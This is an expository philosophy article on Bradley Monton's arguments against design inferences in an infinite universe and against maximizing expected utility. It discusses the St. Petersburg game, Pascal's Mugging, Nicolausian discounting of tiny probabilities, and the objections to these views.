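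*Design Inferences in an Infinite Universe* (2009) sets out the conditions: space must be infinite, stars and planets must exist throughout it, and regions must differ enough from one another. William Dembski had proposed that a patterned event with a probability below 1 in 10¹⁵⁰ cannot be due to chance. He reached this figure by multiplying 10⁸⁰ particles by 10⁴⁵ possible changes of state per second and 10²⁵ seconds. Monton objected that 10⁸⁰ is the number of particles in only the observable part of the universe. An infinite universe provides unlimited opportunities for such events, so Dembski's method could never detect design.

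Monton denied that an infinite universe would explain away every apparent miracle. In such a universe, somebody somewhere would almost certainly walk on water by chance, but without a designer it would still be extremely improbable that a particular man did so in front of us. Life on Earth is different, he argued, because nobody had reason to expect God to choose this planet, so life here is improbable with or without a designer.

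Sarkar criticised the book for using estimates of the probability of life without saying what class of cases they refer to. This is a serious fault in an argument for design, but it matters less for Monton's reply, which works for any probability above zero.

The reply is weaker against Michael Behe's argument from the bacterial flagellum, a rotating filament that bacteria use to swim. Behe calls it irreducibly complex, meaning that it needs all its parts to work, and infers that it is unlikely to have evolved gradually. Observers can exist only where life has arisen, but they could evolve without flagella. If flagella were as improbable as Behe thinks, most inhabited planets would lack them, and finding them here would be more like the case of the man on the water. Monton answered that evolution on any planet would produce some unlikely features. He added that he would not expect a designer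 to want flagella anyway, though he acknowledged that this was speculation.

In 2022 Monton wrote that he did not think evolution "extremely likely" to be true, partly because he knew too little biology and partly because the separate parts of a bacterial flagellum seem to have no use. He had looked for a compelling account and not found one. But biologists have found that many flagellar proteins are related to proteins that do other jobs. The flagellum's export machinery closely resembles the type III secretion system, which some bacteria use to inject proteins into other cells. Genetic comparisons suggest that this system descends from the flagellum, so it is probably not an ancestral stage. It still shows that some of the parts can be useful without the rest, which Monton doubted.

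He is right that nobody can reconstruct every step, but the shared ancestry of these proteins is evidence biologists can test, unlike the "just-so" stories he compared their accounts to. Sarkar had already faulted the book for calling natural selection undirected. Selection is not random with respect to what an organism needs, although the mutations it acts on are.

### Does the argument meet Monton's own standard?

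In *Prolegomena to Any Future Physics-Based Metaphysics*, Monton warned philosophers not to treat quantum theory or general relativity as established truth, because the two conflict. One argument he criticized was the kalam cosmological argument, which says that the universe began to exist and so must have a cause. Its defenders cite the Big Bang as evidence of that beginning. Monton replied that physicists do not know what happened at the extreme energies of the early universe, and that some take seriously a model in which the universe has expanded and contracted forever. He objected on similar grounds to using relativity to refute presentism, the view that only present things exist. Curtis and Robson (2016) note that most philosophers have not accepted this objection.

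Yet Monton's own evidence for an infinite universe also comes from cosmologists who use general relativity. Measurements of the radiation left over from the early universe indicate that space is flat to within about 2%, and flat space is normally infinite. Monton admitted in a footnote that space can be flat and finite, but said that physicists usually reject such shapes. The measurements also cannot exclude a finite universe because a large enough sphere would look flat to any instrument of limited precision.

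Two things reduce the conflict. First, general relativity is most doubtful at very high energies, which matter for the Big Bang but not for the present curvature of space. Second, the reply to design arguments requires only a reasonable credence in an infinite universe. For example, an atheist might have a credence of 0.01 in a designer and think that, without one, the universe is infinite with probability 0.9. If life is certain given a designer or an infinite universe, and practically impossible otherwise, then taking the existence of life into account raises the credence in a designer only to about 0.011. If the probability of an infinite universe were 0.5, the credence would rise only to about 0.02.

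In the 2022 letter, however, Monton gave the infinity of space as a key reason to think God is unlikely to exist. An infinite universe can weaken the evidence for a designer, but it is evidence against one only if an infinite universe is less likely with a designer than without one, and the letter gives no argument for that.

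## Why did Monton argue against maximizing expected utility?

In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility*, Monton argued that people should ignore extremely improbable outcomes when they make decisions, however good or bad those outcomes would be. A person who gambles on such an outcome has only one life in which to win. Monton's reply to design arguments, by contrast, involved many chances, since with enough planets even an extremely improbable event is likely to happen on one of them.

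This conflicts with expected utility theory, which ranks each option X by its expected utility,

EU(X) = Σ p(o) × u(o),

where p(o) and u(o) are the probability and utility of each possible outcome o, and Σ stands for the sum. A large enough utility can therefore make up for any probability above zero.

### The St. Petersburg game and Pascal's Mugging

The Swiss mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli proposed the first version of the St. Petersburg game in 1713. In the standard version, a player tosses a fair coin until it lands heads and wins 2ⁿ dollars if that happens on toss n. The expected winnings are

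½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞.

Someone who maximizes expected winnings should therefore pay any finite price to play. But half of all games pay only $2, and three quarters pay $4 or less. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox* quotes Ian Hacking's estimate that few of us would pay even $25.

In 1738 Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli answered that an extra dollar matters less the more dollars one has. If utility is the logarithm of the prize, for example, the game is worth only as much as a sure $4. But Karl Menger showed in 1934 that larger prizes bring the problem back. If they are $4, $16, $256 and so on, each the square of the one before, the expected logarithm is infinite too. Monton avoided Daniel Bernoulli's answer by paying the prize in days of life, as Kosonen (2022) notes in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*. An extra day arguably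 doesn't lose value when one already has many.

Nick Bostrom published "Pascal's Mugging" in 2009, drawing on informal discussions by Eliezer Yudkowsky and others. In it, a stranger promises to use magic to give you 10¹⁸ happy days if you hand over a little money. Suppose the money is worth one happy day to you and your credence that the stranger is telling the truth is 10⁻¹⁷. The expected return is ten happy days, so you should pay if you maximize expected utility. If your credence is lower, the stranger can promise more days to make up for it.

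Some philosophers think classical decision theory can handle this case. Robin Hanson suggested that credence should fall in proportion to the number of people the stranger claims power over. Kosonen replies that this is less convincing when the promise is only to prolong your own life. Hiller and Hasan (2023) propose a "many muggers" response in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*. They argue that refusing to pay might also bring some vast reward from a source nobody has mentioned, and that such possibilities can offset the stranger's offer.

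### Poor and on death's door

Monton objected that people who maximize expected utility in cases like these will "needlessly end up (with high probability) poor and on death's door". Suppose a woman has 10,000 days left to live, about 27 years, and values every extra day equally. Under expected utility theory, she should give up 9,999 of them to play one St. Petersburg game whose prize is days of life. She would then have a three in four chance of dying within five days, and would gain time only if the first thirteen tosses all landed tails, which has a probability of 1 in 8,192.

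A common defence of maximizing expected utility is that it does well in the long run, because average winnings over many gambles tend to be close to the expected value. The woman cannot count on a long run, since she will probably die after one game. Even a lifetime of gambling may be too short. The forum post *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore* describes someone who accepts a deal with a 10⁻²¹ chance of success every second for sixty years. After about 1.9 billion deals, the probability that none has succeeded is still 0.999999999998.

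The problem also arises in finite games. If the game stops after at most a million tosses, and awards nothing if they are all tails, its expected value is a million days, or about 2,700 years. It will still almost certainly award very few days. Pruss (2023), in *Is St Petersburg really a paradox of infinity?*, argues that for some finite version of the game, a maximizer should accept a decade of torture to play. He takes this as support for Monton. A commenter on the post pointed out that Monton's paper also uses a shortened game.

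### Nicolausian discounting

Monton's remedy is to treat very small probabilities as zero and then maximize expected utility. He called this Nicolausian discounting because Nicolaus Bernoulli had proposed it. Bernoulli wrote in 1714 that very improbable cases "must be neglected and assumed to be zero", in Monton's translation as quoted in Wikipedia's *Nicolausian discounting*. Bernoulli thought that, for the same reason, a ticket in a large lottery with only one or two great prizes is worth less than its share of the prize money.

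Nicholas Smith defended a weaker version in 2014 that allowed people to ignore very small probabilities, whereas Monton's required them to. Smith was concerned with the Pasadena game, which resembles the St. Petersburg game but alternates gains with losses, so its expected value depends on the order in which one adds up the results. Ignoring the improbable results leaves only finitely many, so the order no longer matters.

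With a threshold of one in a million, for example, the chance that heads first comes on toss 19 (1 in 524,288) is large enough to count, but the chance that it first comes on toss 20 (1 in 1,048,576) is not. One therefore ignores every result from toss 20 on. The first nineteen results each contribute 1 unit, so the game is worth 19 units.

Earlier writers took their thresholds from risks that people ignore in daily life. The Comte de Buffon chose 1 in 10,000, his estimate of the chance that a 56-year-old man will die within a day. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768, the difference between the daily risks of death for men of 47 and 37. Monton's own threshold is far lower, about 1 in 2 quadrillion, which is close to the chance of fifty tails in a row. At that threshold, the St. Petersburg game is worth about 50 units. He thought each person could set their own threshold, within reason.

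Because the threshold is so low, someone whose credence in the mugger's promise is one in a trillion must still take it into account, and will pay if the promise is large enough. Monton could reply that a reasonable credence is far lower, or that such a person should choose a higher threshold, but then whether the person pays depends on judgements that the rule does not supply.

### When every outcome is improbable

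A more technical problem is how to divide up the possibilities. In a fair lottery with two million tickets, each ticket has a 1 in 2 million chance of winning. With a threshold of one in a million, you should ignore the possibility of any particular ticket winning, even though one of them must win. Suppose someone offers to pay you the number on the winning ticket in dollars. You are certain to gain something, and the average payment is about $1 million, but under the rule you would ignore every possible payment.

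One answer is to treat equally good outcomes as the same. This works when all the tickets have the same prize, but in the dollar lottery each ticket has a different one. Pruss (2022), in *How to discount small probabilities*, proposes trimming instead. Trimming lowers the best outcomes to the level of a slightly less good one and raises the worst to the level of a slightly better one. The outcomes changed at each end have a total probability of at most half the threshold. In the dollar lottery, this lowers the top payment from $2,000,000 to $1,999,999 and raises the bottom one from $1 to $2, which leaves the average unchanged. With trimming, the St. Petersburg game is worth 22 units.

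Trimming is a clear improvement, but it does not always stop the mugger. Kosonen points out that someone with a non-negligible credence in going to heaven already has a non-negligible chance of an enormous payoff. The mugger's promise is then no longer an outlier, so trimming does not remove it. One could instead compare options state by state and ignore improbable states of the world, but this can lead to preferences that go round in a circle. Kosonen gives an example with a random number from 1 to 100 and a threshold of 2%:

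| Option | If the number is 1 | If it is 2 | If it is 3 to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1,000 | $1,000 | $0 |
| B | $10 | $10 | $10 |
| C | $1,000 | $1 | $1 |

Compared with B, A has a 2% chance of $1,000, which is just large enough to count, so A is better. B is better than C, because the 1% chance on which C wins is too small to count. But when one compares A with C, the numbers 1 and 2 are separate states with a 1% chance each, so one ignores both, and C is better than A. Cibinel (2023), in *A dilemma for Nicolausian discounting*, argues that any precise procedure for discounting leads either to cycles or to the kind of verdict that discounting was supposed to prevent.

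Monton acknowledged that he did not yet have a "perfectly rational, reasonable decision theory" to offer. His examples can still count against maximizing expected utility, even without a finished theory to replace it.

### Small risks that add up

In 2016 Yoaav Isaacs argued that probabilities cannot be rationally neglected, partly because small risks add up over a series of choices. Suppose each press of a button pays one cent and carries a 1 in 2 million chance of death. Someone who neglects probabilities below one in a million would ignore the risk and press. If she set out to press it a million times, she would have about a 39% chance of dying, and would earn $10,000 if she survived.

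Smith and Monton both replied that one should evaluate relevantly similar choices together. The forum post *Some thoughts on fanaticism* similarly suggests that one can think of wearing a seatbelt as a general commitment, since the risk on a single drive is tiny but the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. Evaluating choices together seems the right answer for the button, though it requires some account of which choices belong together. It helps less when the risks fall on different people. In Kosonen's example, someone fires a gun into the air to entertain a crowd. Each person enjoys the shot and runs a negligible risk, so the shot is a good prospect for each individual, although the falling bullet will probably hit somebody.

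Isaacs and others also objected that discounting can make people indifferent to a free benefit. Under the one-in-a-million rule, a free ticket with a 1 in 2 million chance of $1 million is worth no more than no ticket. In *Deontological decision theory*, Barrington (2022) adds that people who exclude improbable states will be indifferent between a small risk and a much smaller one. Monton proposed adding a dominance principle to the rule, under which people should choose one option over another if it is at least as good whatever happens and better in some possible case. He also argued that expected utility theory has a similar fault. For example, an ideally sharp dart has probability zero of hitting any given point, so a prize for hitting that point adds nothing to expected utility.

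Using tiny probabilities only to break ties would not always prevent discounting from favoring a worse option. In another of Kosonen's examples, probabilities below 3% are ignored. Option A gives a 50% chance of $10 and a 1% chance of $100, while B gives a 49% chance of $10 and a 2% chance of $100. They differ in just one state, where B pays $100 and A pays $10. Ignoring the $100 prizes and rescaling the other probabilities to add up to 1 makes A worth $5.05 and B only $5, so A is chosen even though it is worse. Eliminating dominated options before discounting avoids this result. Kosonen considers that fix ad hoc, though people who find Monton's cases compelling may think this a minor drawback.

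### Timidity or recklessness

Beckstead and Thomas argue in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every theory for ranking gambles has at least one of three faults. Reckless theories rank a chance of a large enough prize above any sure benefit, however small the chance. Timid theories imply that, at some point, no improvement in a prize can make up for a slightly lower chance of winning it. The remaining theories are not transitive, meaning that A can be better than B and B better than C without A being better than C.

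They illustrate the choice with a woman who has one year to live. The devil offers her ten happy years with probability 0.999, then a hundred years with probability 0.999², and so on. Each trade seems good, but after 50,000 of them her chance of surviving is about 2 × 10⁻²². Someone who discounts small probabilities will eventually refuse a trade, which is timid. But with Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion, she will accept about 35,000 trades before refusing. By then she is almost certain to die, which is the outcome Monton wanted to prevent. A threshold high enough to stop her early, such as one in ten, would make people ignore serious risks.

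A vague threshold makes the point of refusal less abrupt but does not remove this problem. Barrett gives a more general reply in *In Defence of Moderation*. He argues that some arguments for recklessness work only against the less plausible moderate theories, and that the others raise problems that reckless theories also face.

One such difficulty involves the principle that we can ignore events in a distant galaxy if our choices do not affect them. Defenders of recklessness have used this principle to argue for their view, but Jeffrey Sanford Russell showed in 2021 that a general form of it conflicts with dominance. Take a game that creates 2ⁿ happy lives if a coin first lands heads on toss n, and a worse game that creates 2ⁿ − 1. The principle implies that two copies of the better game, one here and one far away, are better than two copies of the worse game. But suppose the same dime settles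 both copies of the better game, so that each creates 2ⁿ lives if it first lands heads on toss n. A penny then decides which copy of the worse game creates 1 life, while the other creates 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 1. Each copy alone has the right odds, but both pairs always create exactly 2ⁿ⁺¹ lives. One could limit the principle to gambles with finitely many outcomes, but Russell saw no good reason for that limit.

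### Money pumps

A money pump is a series of trades that is certain to leave someone worse off. Kosonen uses one to argue against the best versions of discounting, including those that trim the extremes. Suppose Ben's threshold is 2% and he holds a ticket with a 98% chance of $1. In the other 2% of cases, he has to toss a coin that wins him $1 or loses him $1 million. The chance of losing the million is 1%, so he ignores it and values the ticket at 99 cents.

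Ben also knows that, if the gamble reaches the coin toss, someone will offer to let him out of it for free. He would accept, because a loss with a probability of one half is no longer negligible. If he keeps this option, his ticket gives him a 98% chance of $1 and nothing otherwise, which he values at 98 cents. So he will pay half a cent now to give up the option. He ends up paying for a gamble that he could have kept for free by declining both trades.

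Kosonen argues that Monton's advice to evaluate similar choices together does not help here. Ben could avoid the loss by resolving in advance to refuse the way out. But he would then have to accept an even chance of losing $1 million when he could leave without losing anything, and Kosonen doubts that any reasonable theory would recommend this. A better reply is that, as Kosonen acknowledges, people who maximize expected utility with no upper limit on utility are also open to money pumps. This weakens the objection when they raise it, but not when it comes from people who think utility has a limit.

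### The defence of expected utility

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave the best-known formal argument for expected utility theory. They showed that anyone whose preferences satisfy four conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility. The preferences must cover all options and be transitive. Mixing the same third option into both sides of a comparison must not change them, which is the condition Ben violates. Finally, if the person prefers A to B and B to C, they must prefer some gamble between A and C to B, and prefer B to some other gamble between A and C.

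These conditions also imply that utility has an upper limit, so the St. Petersburg game cannot have infinite expected utility. Monton's argument is therefore strongest against a theory that many decision theorists already reject. But the limit has drawbacks. It implies that saving some very large number of lives for certain is better than saving any greater number with a probability just below one. A very high limit can also leave the practical problem unsolved, because a shortened St. Petersburg game needs only large finite prizes.

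A commenter on Pruss's 2023 post objected that utility makes no sense if one discounts. On this view, to call A twice as valuable as B just means that an even chance of A is worth as much as B for certain. Pruss answered that we can judge directly that saving two people from drowning is twice as valuable as saving one, without being sure whether an even chance of saving two is as good as saving one for certain. Monton's argument needs something like this answer, since it assumes that one can say how good a prize is before deciding how to gamble on it.

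Other defenders accept that maximizing can go badly. *Expected Utility Maximization*, an essay on utilitarianism.net, defends choosing options that will predictably lose. In *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, Zhao argues that all but the most risk-averse people would prefer always choosing the highest expected value over a long series of decisions, and that this preference should guide each decision. This is a good reason to accept many moderate risks, but a weaker reason to accept gambles with so little chance of success that nobody could expect to win one in a lifetime.

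Rethink Priorities' *An Epistemic Defense of Rounding Down* changes the credences instead of the decision rule. It argues that evidence is often too coarse to support a definite probability for a very improbable outcome, and that in such cases there is sometimes good reason to round the probability down to zero. This applies to Pascal's Mugging, where nobody can say whether the right credence is 10⁻¹⁵ or 10⁻³⁰, but not to the St. Petersburg game, where a fair coin gives exact probabilities.

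### The far future

Longtermists hold that, in the most important decisions, the effect on the far future matters most. Since an enormous number of people may live then, even a tiny chance of preventing extinction can have a very high expected value. Discounting small probabilities seems to threaten this reasoning. *Summary*, a digest of Kosonen's work on the question, lists three arguments for this: the risk of extinction may be small enough to ignore, the future may contain too few people once one ignores unlikely outcomes such as space settlement, or each person's chance of making a difference may be negligible.

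Kosonen rejects all three arguments, though discounting might still change what longtermists should work on. The argument about making a difference is the hardest to answer. In one example, an asteroid is approaching and five million defence systems each have a 1 in 2 million chance of stopping it. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid will hit, but if they all fire, the chance of stopping it is about 92%. To get the right result, operators must consider what they can achieve together. But in that case, what one operator should do depends on the choices of others far away, even if she cannot influence them.

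The choice of threshold also matters. If a donor can lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion, Buffon's threshold of 1 in 10,000 would exclude that reduction. Monton's threshold of 1 in 2 quadrillion would include it, because one in a billion is two million times greater.
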